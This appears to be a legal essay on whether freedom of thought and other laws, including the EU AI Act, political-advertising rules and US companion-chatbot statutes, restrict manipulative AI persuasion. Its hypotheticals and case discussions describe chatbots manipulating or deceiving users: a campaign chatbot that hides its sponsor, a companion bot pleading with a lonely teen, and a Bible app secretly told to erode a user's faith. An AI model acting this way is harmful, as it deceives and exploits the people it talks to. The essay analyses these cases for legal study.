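In *Freedom of thought*, Ligthart and van de Pol (2025) note that this freedom overlaps with the right to private life in Article 8 of the ECHR. Both can protect mental privacy and mental integrity, but only freedom of thought does so absolutely, so courts need a way to decide which protection applies. Ligthart and van de Pol suggest considering the mental effects of an interference, the method that caused them, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. They developed these factors for brain technology in criminal justice, where a suspect in custody faces the power of the state.

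If a court applied the factors to persuasion, the sugar-tax voter would probably get only qualified protection, because she is an adult, she was at home, the chatbot used only words, and she can change her mind again. The court could then weigh her interests against the campaign's freedom of expression. It might uphold a rule requiring the campaign to identify itself and reject a ban on its chatbot, which seems about right. But she would lose the main advantage of relying on freedom of thought, which was that the court could not weigh the tax's health benefits against her interests.

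The factors don't explain what kind of wrong deserves an absolute ban. *Enslaving Minds* (Ligthart, 2025) suggests exploitation, because international lawyers have treated it as the central wrong behind the absolute ban on slavery. The article cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who says an exploiter uses a person's vulnerability to gain control over them, then uses that control to benefit. It also argues that the wrong can't be manipulation, because manipulation is sometimes justified.

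This idea would separate some of the hard cases. The company whose companion chatbot pleads with a lonely fifteen-year-old uses his loneliness to control how he spends his evenings, and it profits from the hours he stays. The campaign group used the voter's worry about her father, but a twenty-minute conversation gave it no comparable control over her. Most advocacy would fall outside the ban for the same reason. But the idea may be too narrow. Most philosophers think an exploiter must benefit at the victim's expense, so a government that indoctrinated people only for what it believed was their own good might not be exploiting them, even though an absolute right to freedom of thought ought to forbid that indoctrination.

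Ligthart's *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) goes further and challenges the assumption that the right is completely absolute in existing law. It proposes a few implied limitations, none of which may impair the right's essence. These could allow, for example, medicating a psychotic patient to prevent imminent harm or requiring a witness to reveal a memory in court.

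Some limits seem necessary, as the witness example shows, since few people would abolish compulsory testimony. But limits designed for emergencies and courtrooms don't protect ordinary persuaders. Someone trying to change a voter's mind about a tax, for example, isn't preventing imminent danger. To protect such persuasion, a court would have to add freedom of expression as another implied limit. If it did so without keeping a well-defined core, freedom of thought would in practice become a qualified right.

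### Freedom of opinion as a complement

A European court could avoid much of the conflict by relying on the freedom to hold opinions in Article 10 of the ECHR, as Rinaldi proposes. Article 10 also protects the persuader's expression, so the court could consider both interests under one article without either automatically taking priority.

This would deprive the voter of absolute protection, and it wouldn't work under the ICCPR, which allows no limits on the right to hold opinions. Teo regards the freedoms of thought and opinion as largely interchangeable and treats both as absolute. If that is correct, a claimant who relies on freedom of opinion instead of freedom of thought before the Human Rights Committee raises the same conflict under a different article.

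### Alegre's absolute bans

Susie Alegre accepts that the right should bar some kinds of persuasion outright. Ligthart quotes her suggestion from 2017 that the right would rule out "any technology designed to manipulate the way we think or feel". She expected this to have significant consequences for marketers, advertisers and governments that use nudges. She has since argued that regulators should define practices that are never permissible and apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious risk before the evidence is conclusive. She thinks the law should prohibit techniques, whoever uses them, and should not steer people towards the thoughts officials consider best.

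Banning a technique is less dangerous than banning a message. Suppose a law prohibited campaign chatbots from drafting several replies and sending the one a model predicts will change the listener's mind most, as Hackenburg and colleagues' system did. The law would apply equally to supporters and opponents of the sugar tax, and both could still make any argument. Officials could check compliance by inspecting the software, without judging what it had said.

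But Alegre's 2017 wording covers far more than that. A composer who writes sad music for a charity's film wants to change how the audience feels, and whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Ligthart also quotes, warns that a legal right not to be manipulated runs "the risk of overbreadth". Even the narrow ban on selecting replies would stop a health charity from using the technique to persuade smokers to quit, unless lawmakers made an exception for good causes, and then the ban would no longer be absolute.

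The precautionary principle is also harder to apply to speech than to chemicals, because governments normally have to show that a restriction on speech is necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only correlations with aggression. O'Callaghan and colleagues list fears of violent video games among past moral panics, along with fears of gory comic books in the 1950s and of satanic abuse in day care centres in the 1980s. In a moral panic, society reacts far out of proportion to the danger, and they ask whether current fears about neurotechnology, big data and AI might be another example.

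Experiments have shown that chatbots can change opinions, which sets them apart from the subliminal advertising that frightened people in 1957. But Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an everyday assistant had only a tiny effect. A ban based on the fear that assistants will quietly change people's political views would therefore be premature. The evidence for regulating chatbots built for political campaigns is better.

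### *Garcia* and whether AI output is speech

The conflict would disappear if a chatbot's words were not protected speech. An American court came close to deciding this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google.

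The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026), the company argued that the First Amendment gave users the right to receive what the chatbot told them, and that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service.

In her May 2025 ruling, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and other protected media without explaining what made a language model's words expressive. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others continue.

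The ruling left the question open. In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas would help the lonely fifteen-year-old, who could argue that the chatbot's pleas in response to a goodbye were a design defect. It would help the sugar-tax voter much less, because her complaint is closely tied to the arguments that changed her mind.

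AI companies still make the speech argument. Schneier reports that OpenAI invoked the First Amendment in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, and that xAI told a federal court in Colorado in spring 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act. In another case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence. In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

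Judges may protect some automated choices and not others. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the decision, says it protects a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. The decision concerned recommendations, so it doesn't settle whether model-generated text is speech.

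Schneier argues that the First Amendment protects expressive choices, and that words no person chose are a product the company should be held responsible for. He accuses AI companies of calling output speech when someone wants to regulate it, and blaming the machine or the user when it causes harm. His argument works best for a companion chatbot that produces a guilt trip nobody wrote or approved. The sugar-tax chatbot is different because a campaign group chose the conclusion and told the chatbot to argue for it. Nobody at the group wrote the individual sentences, but the group is still expressing a view, just as a politician is when a speechwriter chooses the words.

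Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say. If chatbots' words had no protection, a government could order every chatbot to praise its policies, creating something close to the state model, and the companies could not challenge the order on free speech grounds.

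The companies could still be liable even if the output counted as speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. Defamation law has long made people liable for some of what they say. A court could therefore call the sugar-tax chatbot's arguments speech and still hold the campaign liable for deceiving the voter, if a law forbade that deception.

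### The listener's right to receive speech

Even if a machine has no right to speak, people may have a right to hear it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court held that the law burdened the addressees' First Amendment rights, so it did not have to decide whether the foreign publishers had any.

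AI companies can use the same reasoning, as Character Technologies did. A voter who wants to discuss the sugar tax with a chatbot loses something if the government forbids the conversation, whoever or whatever produces the words. This is the best American argument against a ban on persuasive AI, and it doesn't depend on giving machines rights.

The sugar-tax voter could use it too. The recipients in *Lamont* wanted political material that the government distrusted, and they knew roughly what it was, but the voter didn't know what she was receiving. A rule that made the campaign identify itself would serve her interest as a listener, because she could still have the whole conversation and would be able to judge it better.

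American law doesn't always require speakers to give listeners that information, though. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. It later upheld disclosure rules for political advertising in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The campaign group would compare itself to the woman with the leaflets, but a paid operation that talks to thousands of voters looks more like an advertiser.

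In the United States, speech usually prevails when it conflicts with freedom of thought. The country has ratified the ICCPR, but declared that the treaty's main articles are not enforceable in its courts without further legislation. An American claimant therefore cannot invoke the treaty's absolute right in court against a First Amendment defence.

### *Animal Defenders* and political advertising in Europe

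Whether AI output is speech matters less at the European Court of Human Rights. Article 10 of the ECHR protects companies and associations as well as individuals, and in *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990) the Court held that it covers the means of transmitting information as well as the content. A campaign group could therefore claim that its chatbot is a means of expressing its own views, and the dispute would then be about whether the state could justify restricting it.

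*Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013) shows how far a state may go in limiting speech. The campaign group wanted to show a television advertisement in which a girl in chains appeared in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. British law banned paid political advertising on television and radio, including any advertisement by a body with mainly political aims. The group argued that the ban violated its freedom of expression.

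The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that the United Kingdom wanted to stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate by buying access to the most influential media. It gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban, and to the group's other ways of campaigning, including the press, leaflets and the internet. It also accepted that a general ban could be fairer than judging advertisements one by one, which might lead to arbitrary decisions and prolonged litigation.

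A government could use the *Animal Defenders* judgment to defend a ban on paid political chatbots, arguing that the ban applies to every side, leaves other media open, and prevents the richest campaign from having the most conversations. It would not have to mention freedom of thought or prove that any chatbot had manipulated anyone. The judgment is therefore more useful for the ten million voters than for someone with an individual complaint.

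The comparison is weaker for chatbots because the majority relied on the special power of broadcasting and thought that online information had less impact, since people choose what to look at. People also choose to use a chatbot, so the campaign would quote that passage. The government could cite recent experiments in which conversations with chatbots changed opinions more than a written message from the same model did, or than a typical campaign advertisement does. It is hard to predict whether that would be enough, because the 2013 case was decided by one vote. In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), the Court had ruled against a similar Swiss ban, also in a case about an animal welfare advertisement.

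*Animal Defenders* also establishes only what a state may prohibit. British viewers had no right to demand the ban, and the Court treated the case as one about a qualified right. If a government can already restrict political chatbots this way, it has little need for an absolute right whose limits nobody has agreed on.

### Who decides which influences are legitimate?

Five of the dissenting judges in *Animal Defenders* objected that "well-intentioned paternalism" does not help democracy. They thought a state that silences some speakers to improve the debate misunderstands what a free debate is. Judge Martens had made a similar objection in *Kokkinakis*, where he would have let people decide for themselves which religious arguments to hear.

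Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, adds that protecting one person's cognitive liberty undermines other people's ability to use theirs, and that the technologies people fear are not relevantly different from ordinary, frequent intrusions on the mind. The point about other people's liberty is persuasive for speech, because trying to convince others is part of how people use their own minds. The comparison with ordinary intrusions fits a chatbot that argues openly better than one that secretly works for a campaign, because people can discount what they know is a sales pitch, but the sugar-tax voter had no reason to.

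That difference also limits the charge of paternalism. The state acts paternalistically when it overrides a person's choice for her own good. The voter never chose to talk to a campaign, so telling her that she is talking to one doesn't override her choice. The objection is stronger where disclosure fails. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people warned about a flattering chatbot were still influenced by it. If warnings don't work, a government that wants to protect people may have to ban the flattery, even for adults who know about it and enjoy it. It would then need a much better reason than a belief that they would think more clearly without it. Children are different, because the law already lets adults make many decisions for them.

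Sceptics also have reason to worry that governments could use an absolute right against speakers. Russia justified its ban on the Moscow Jehovah's Witnesses partly by accusing them of violating citizens' freedom of conscience through "mind control". The European Court could reject the ban partly because it interfered disproportionately with freedom of religion and association. If Russia had been able to argue that its citizens' absolute rights were at stake, and that no competing right could count, the judges would have had to decide the case entirely on whether mind control had occurred, and in a country without independent courts nobody would check that claim.

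A court can prevent this by keeping the right absolute only when an individual complains that the state has interfered with her thoughts. When the state restricts someone else's speech to protect her thoughts, it should still have to prove that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The European Court already did something similar in the Greek cases, where it treated the listeners' freedom of thought as one of the "rights and freedoms of others" that may justify a limit. A court that takes this approach must give up the claim that freedom of thought always overrides freedom of expression. In the sugar-tax example, the government could silence the campaign to protect the voter's mind only if it proved that doing so was necessary and proportionate, even if the voter herself demanded it.

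## Which laws already restrict manipulative AI?

Legislators have restricted some kinds of AI persuasion before courts have decided what freedom of thought forbids. Unlike human rights treaties, their statutes bind companies directly, and regulators can enforce them with fines. The broadest is the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which took effect in stages from August 2024. Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices, including some kinds of manipulation. The ban covers politics and private life as well as commerce.

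### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator has to establish all these conditions and a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

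The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, like an image flashed too quickly to notice. A manipulative technique undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. The Commission's examples include background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to someone's personal data. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, such as a chatbot imitating a friend's voice.

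According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Without that change, the ban would have missed nearly everything a chatbot does, because people consciously read its messages. Similarly, the words in *Waller v. Osbourne* did not count as a subliminal message because listeners could consciously hear them.

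The Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which would cover Adams tempting a recovering alcoholic to drink. The ban can also apply to unintended manipulation, since a system can learn to manipulate people from its training data or from users' approval. But the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm.

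**Distorted behaviour and an impaired decision.** The effect on behaviour must be substantial. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, an approach the Commission takes from consumer law. If the manipulation is too personalized for an average to be useful, they can look at a particular individual instead. They only have to show that the technique is likely to work, not that it already has. That is much easier than proving what caused two deaths, as the Judas Priest families had to do.

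**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and on how vulnerable the victims are. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. In another, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent on it and may drive some to suicide.

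The Commission also describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers this lawful under Article 5 because the long-term health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort, but such benefits could not justify interfering with an absolute right.

### Age, disability and social situation

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, this is because these people are already less able to protect themselves.

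Its examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and software that finds people in poor postcodes and offers them predatory loans. Another is a chatbot that detects migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremist views and violence. The chatbot first changes their beliefs, but the harm in this example is the violence.

The lonely fifteen-year-old has a strong case under Article 5(1)(b). The Commission mentions systems that simulate human emotion and foster "unhealthy emotional attachment" in children, and says they can manipulate how long a child keeps using them. It distinguishes them from ordinary efforts to keep users interested. A lonely forty-year-old man could not rely on Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission regards loneliness as something anybody may experience, not as a social or economic situation. He would have to show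 that the app used a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a).

### Where the Commission puts lawful persuasion

According to the Commission, persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but the persuader is open about the system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Manipulation usually relies on hidden techniques and often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense. For example, software may lawfully analyse customers' emotions if it does so openly to give them better support, but it is manipulative if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them a higher price when they are most likely to pay.

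Consent can affect whether a technique is allowed. For example, the Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if learners knew about them and freely agreed. Obeying other laws, such as those on data protection, also counts in a company's favour.

Parts of this description are too strict for a definition. The Commission says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, but a campaigner can argue honestly for higher taxes even if her interests are opposed to her listener's. Openness is the more useful criterion. The sugar-tax chatbot fails it because the campaign group concealed the system's objective, so the Commission would probably call the conversation manipulative. The voter would still lose under Article 5, because supporting a tax on soft drinks did her no significant harm.

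### A change of faith and a change of medicine

The main difference between the Act and the human right is that the Act requires harm. The Commission says that a technique can impair how people form opinions and beliefs, but under the Act this impairment counts only if it leads to a decision that causes harm.

Suppose a retired teacher with diabetes studies the Bible every morning with a free AI app. The developer belongs to a small religious movement and has secretly instructed the app to undermine her church's teaching. Over a year, the app leaves out Bible passages, misquotes theologians and steers her doubts until she no longer holds the beliefs she has had since childhood. She is content, she has lost no money, and her friends still visit.

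The Act would not cover this because, although the app deceived her and changed what she believes, nobody has suffered significant harm. Under Keese and Leiser's test for freedom of thought, it would be an especially clear violation, since the influence was hidden, prolonged and aimed at her religion, and the developer knew far more than she did.

If the app also convinced her that faith would cure her diabetes, and she stopped taking insulin, the Act would prohibit this. The app would have deceived her into a medical decision that she would not otherwise have made and that could kill her. A regulator would not have to wait until she fell ill, because a reasonable likelihood of harm is enough.

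The Act also does little about small effects on very many people. The Commission considers how many people are affected when it assesses how significant a harm is, but says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". A shift of 2.5 points towards a candidate in each of ten million voters would not meet that condition, so on this reading the Act protects those voters no better than an individual right does.

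### Enforcement by December 2026

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, probably including a campaign's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

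EU member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list showed a contact point for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case about incidents at AI laboratories, not manipulation. No regulator is known to have fined anyone for manipulation under Article 5, so the Commission's examples are still predictions about how the law will work. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

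The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports two additions to Article 5, which from 2 December prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The summaries of the amendment mention no change to the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people can complain to the authorities about breaches of the new bans or enforce the bans directly in court, and that the 2025 guidelines remain in place.

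Since August, another part of the Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. This would have helped the users of the Reddit forum, but not the sugar-tax voter, who already knew she was talking to a machine.

### Interfaces, traders and political campaigns

Other EU laws cover manipulation that causes no significant harm, but each applies only in a limited setting. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A typical example of these "dark patterns" makes it easy to subscribe and very hard to cancel. The rule applies to platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so it usually does not cover a chatbot on its own website. It also excludes practices that consumer or data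 protection law already covers.

The main consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers. A regulator only has to show that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a product. The Commission points out that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The directive also treats exploiting a serious misfortune as a sign of an aggressive practice, so it fits the case of the burglar-alarm salesman who visited a widow three weeks after the funeral. But it covers only commercial dealings, so it doesn't apply to a campaign group seeking someone's support for a tax.

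On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but the proposal's article on advertising forbids profiling only if the profile uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, or if the trader is reasonably sure of dealing with a minor.

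*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text.

The sugar-tax voter's best EU claim comes from the regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, and requires a label that names the sponsor. A campaign may use personal data to target people online only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly agreed to that use. It may not profile them using sensitive data at all. The campaign group named no sponsor, so it probably broke the labelling rule. It also didn't ask for consent to use the voter's data, but it is less certain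 to have broken the targeting rules, because legislators wrote those mainly for advertisements that reach selected people, and a chatbot adapts its arguments after the conversation has begun.

This regulation gives the voter what she was missing, and no one has to decide whether her opinion of the tax is a "thought", whether the chatbot changed it, or whether the change was bad for her.

### The Council of Europe's convention

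The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty comes closer to the language of freedom of thought than any of the EU rules. Article 5 requires states to adopt measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". Unlike the ban in the AI Act, this clause concerns opinions themselves and does not mention harm.

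However, the clause asks only for measures that "seek to" protect this ability, and each state chooses its own. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but states have more choice about how to deal with other private companies. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. It creates no court to hear complaints from individuals. A voter could cite it to support a claim under another law but could not sue a campaign group for breaking it.

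### Companion chatbots in American states

American legislators have concentrated on chatbots that form relationships with users, especially children. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on these products (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most deal with telling users that the chatbot is AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

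California's law dates from October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the law as meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to users who talk about self-harm. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must always disclose this to users they know are minors. Injured users can sue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* highlights this provision because the damages could be large.

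These duties don't address most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. A chatbot can disclose that it is artificial and still plead with a user not to leave. California went further in September 2026 by requiring developers to assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

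On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that regulates how chatbots behave. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that these features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, and that companies must check users' ages. The state's attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data or the closure of the chatbot, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

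States can also use older laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Companies may respond to such suits and statutes with the free speech defence they raised in *Garcia*.

The European Commission has proposed similar rules for children. Its draft KIDS Act of September 2026 would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it.

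The table shows how the main rules would apply to the sugar-tax voter and to the fifteen-year-old if each lived where the rule applies.

| Rule | Sugar-tax voter | Lonely fifteen-year-old | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation and exploitation | No, because she suffered no significant harm | Probably protected | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No, unless a platform runs the chatbot | Only if the companion is part of a platform | In force |
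| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No, because nobody sold her anything | Possibly protected | In force |
| Political advertising regulation | Probably protected | No | Applies since October 2025 |
| Draft KIDS Act | No | Protected | Proposed |
| California's 2025 companion law | No, because her chatbot offered no continuing relationship | Disclosure and crisis procedures | In force |
| New York's 2026 companion law | No | Protected from a list of features | From January 2027 |

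### Too narrow, or enough?

Critics say Article 5 protects people inadequately. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) draws on cognitive psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI could use, and proposes rewording the bans on manipulation and exploitation. Clearer definitions would help regulators recognise a technique, but they would not help the Bible student, because the harm requirement would remain.

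Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, makes a different criticism, that legislators did not design the AI Act for people who form relationships with chatbots. A companion chatbot may remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed them and promise always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but months of them may leave the child dependent. The KIDS Act is meant to address this, but Roeingh doubts that companies can predict when attachment will become dependency. Its ban on chatbot memory could also backfire, since a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts overnight would lack vital context the next day. The draft therefore includes a safety exception.

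The opposite view is that specific laws like these make the human right unnecessary for dealing with private persuaders. Judge Pettiti took a similar position in *Kokkinakis*, where he wanted ordinary criminal law to deal with brainwashing. The statutes have advantages over Article 18 of the ICCPR. They bind companies, and legislators can openly balance the interests of speakers and listeners, which a court applying an absolute right cannot do. Regulators can demand a company's test results. Legislators can also require every campaign chatbot to name its sponsor without calling any chatbot a violation of human rights.

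This view is persuasive for the sugar-tax voter. A labelling rule that she can explain in one sentence is more useful to her than an absolute right that no court has applied to a conversation like hers. The view is less persuasive for the Bible student, because no consumer or election law clearly covers an app that sells nothing and supports no candidate, and the AI Act does not cover a change of faith that harms nobody. Data protection law might restrict what the developer does with her personal data, but it does little to restrict a deception that doesn't need that data.

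### What the right could still add

The right to freedom of thought could guide how judges read the statutes. The Commission includes it among the rights that Article 5 aims to uphold, and says that courts must interpret the Act in light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights treaties. A judge who did so might hold that the Bible student had suffered psychological harm, because the app had damaged her ability to judge her own religion. But the Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the highest fines. And the Act would still require harm, so a judge who thought she was unharmed would have to rule against her.

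The right to freedom of thought matters more when the persuader is a government. The AI Act applies to public authorities, but it excludes systems used solely for defence or national security, and each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. A ministry that used a model to promote official doctrine would probably not cause the kinds of harm that the Act's ban on manipulation requires. Freedom of thought has no exception for national security and can be violated without such harm, and under the ICCPR it also binds governments outside the EU.

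Legislators can also change a statute. The European Parliament approved the 2026 amendments to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Those amendments added two bans to Article 5, but a later majority could remove some. Judges can use a right in a constitution or the EU Charter to review legislation, as Spain's Constitutional Court did when it struck down the rule on voters' political opinions. If a parliament passed a statute allowing its health ministry to use hidden persuasion during an epidemic, the ministry could cite that statute against any claim under ordinary law. A citizen would need a right that ranks above the statute to challenge it.
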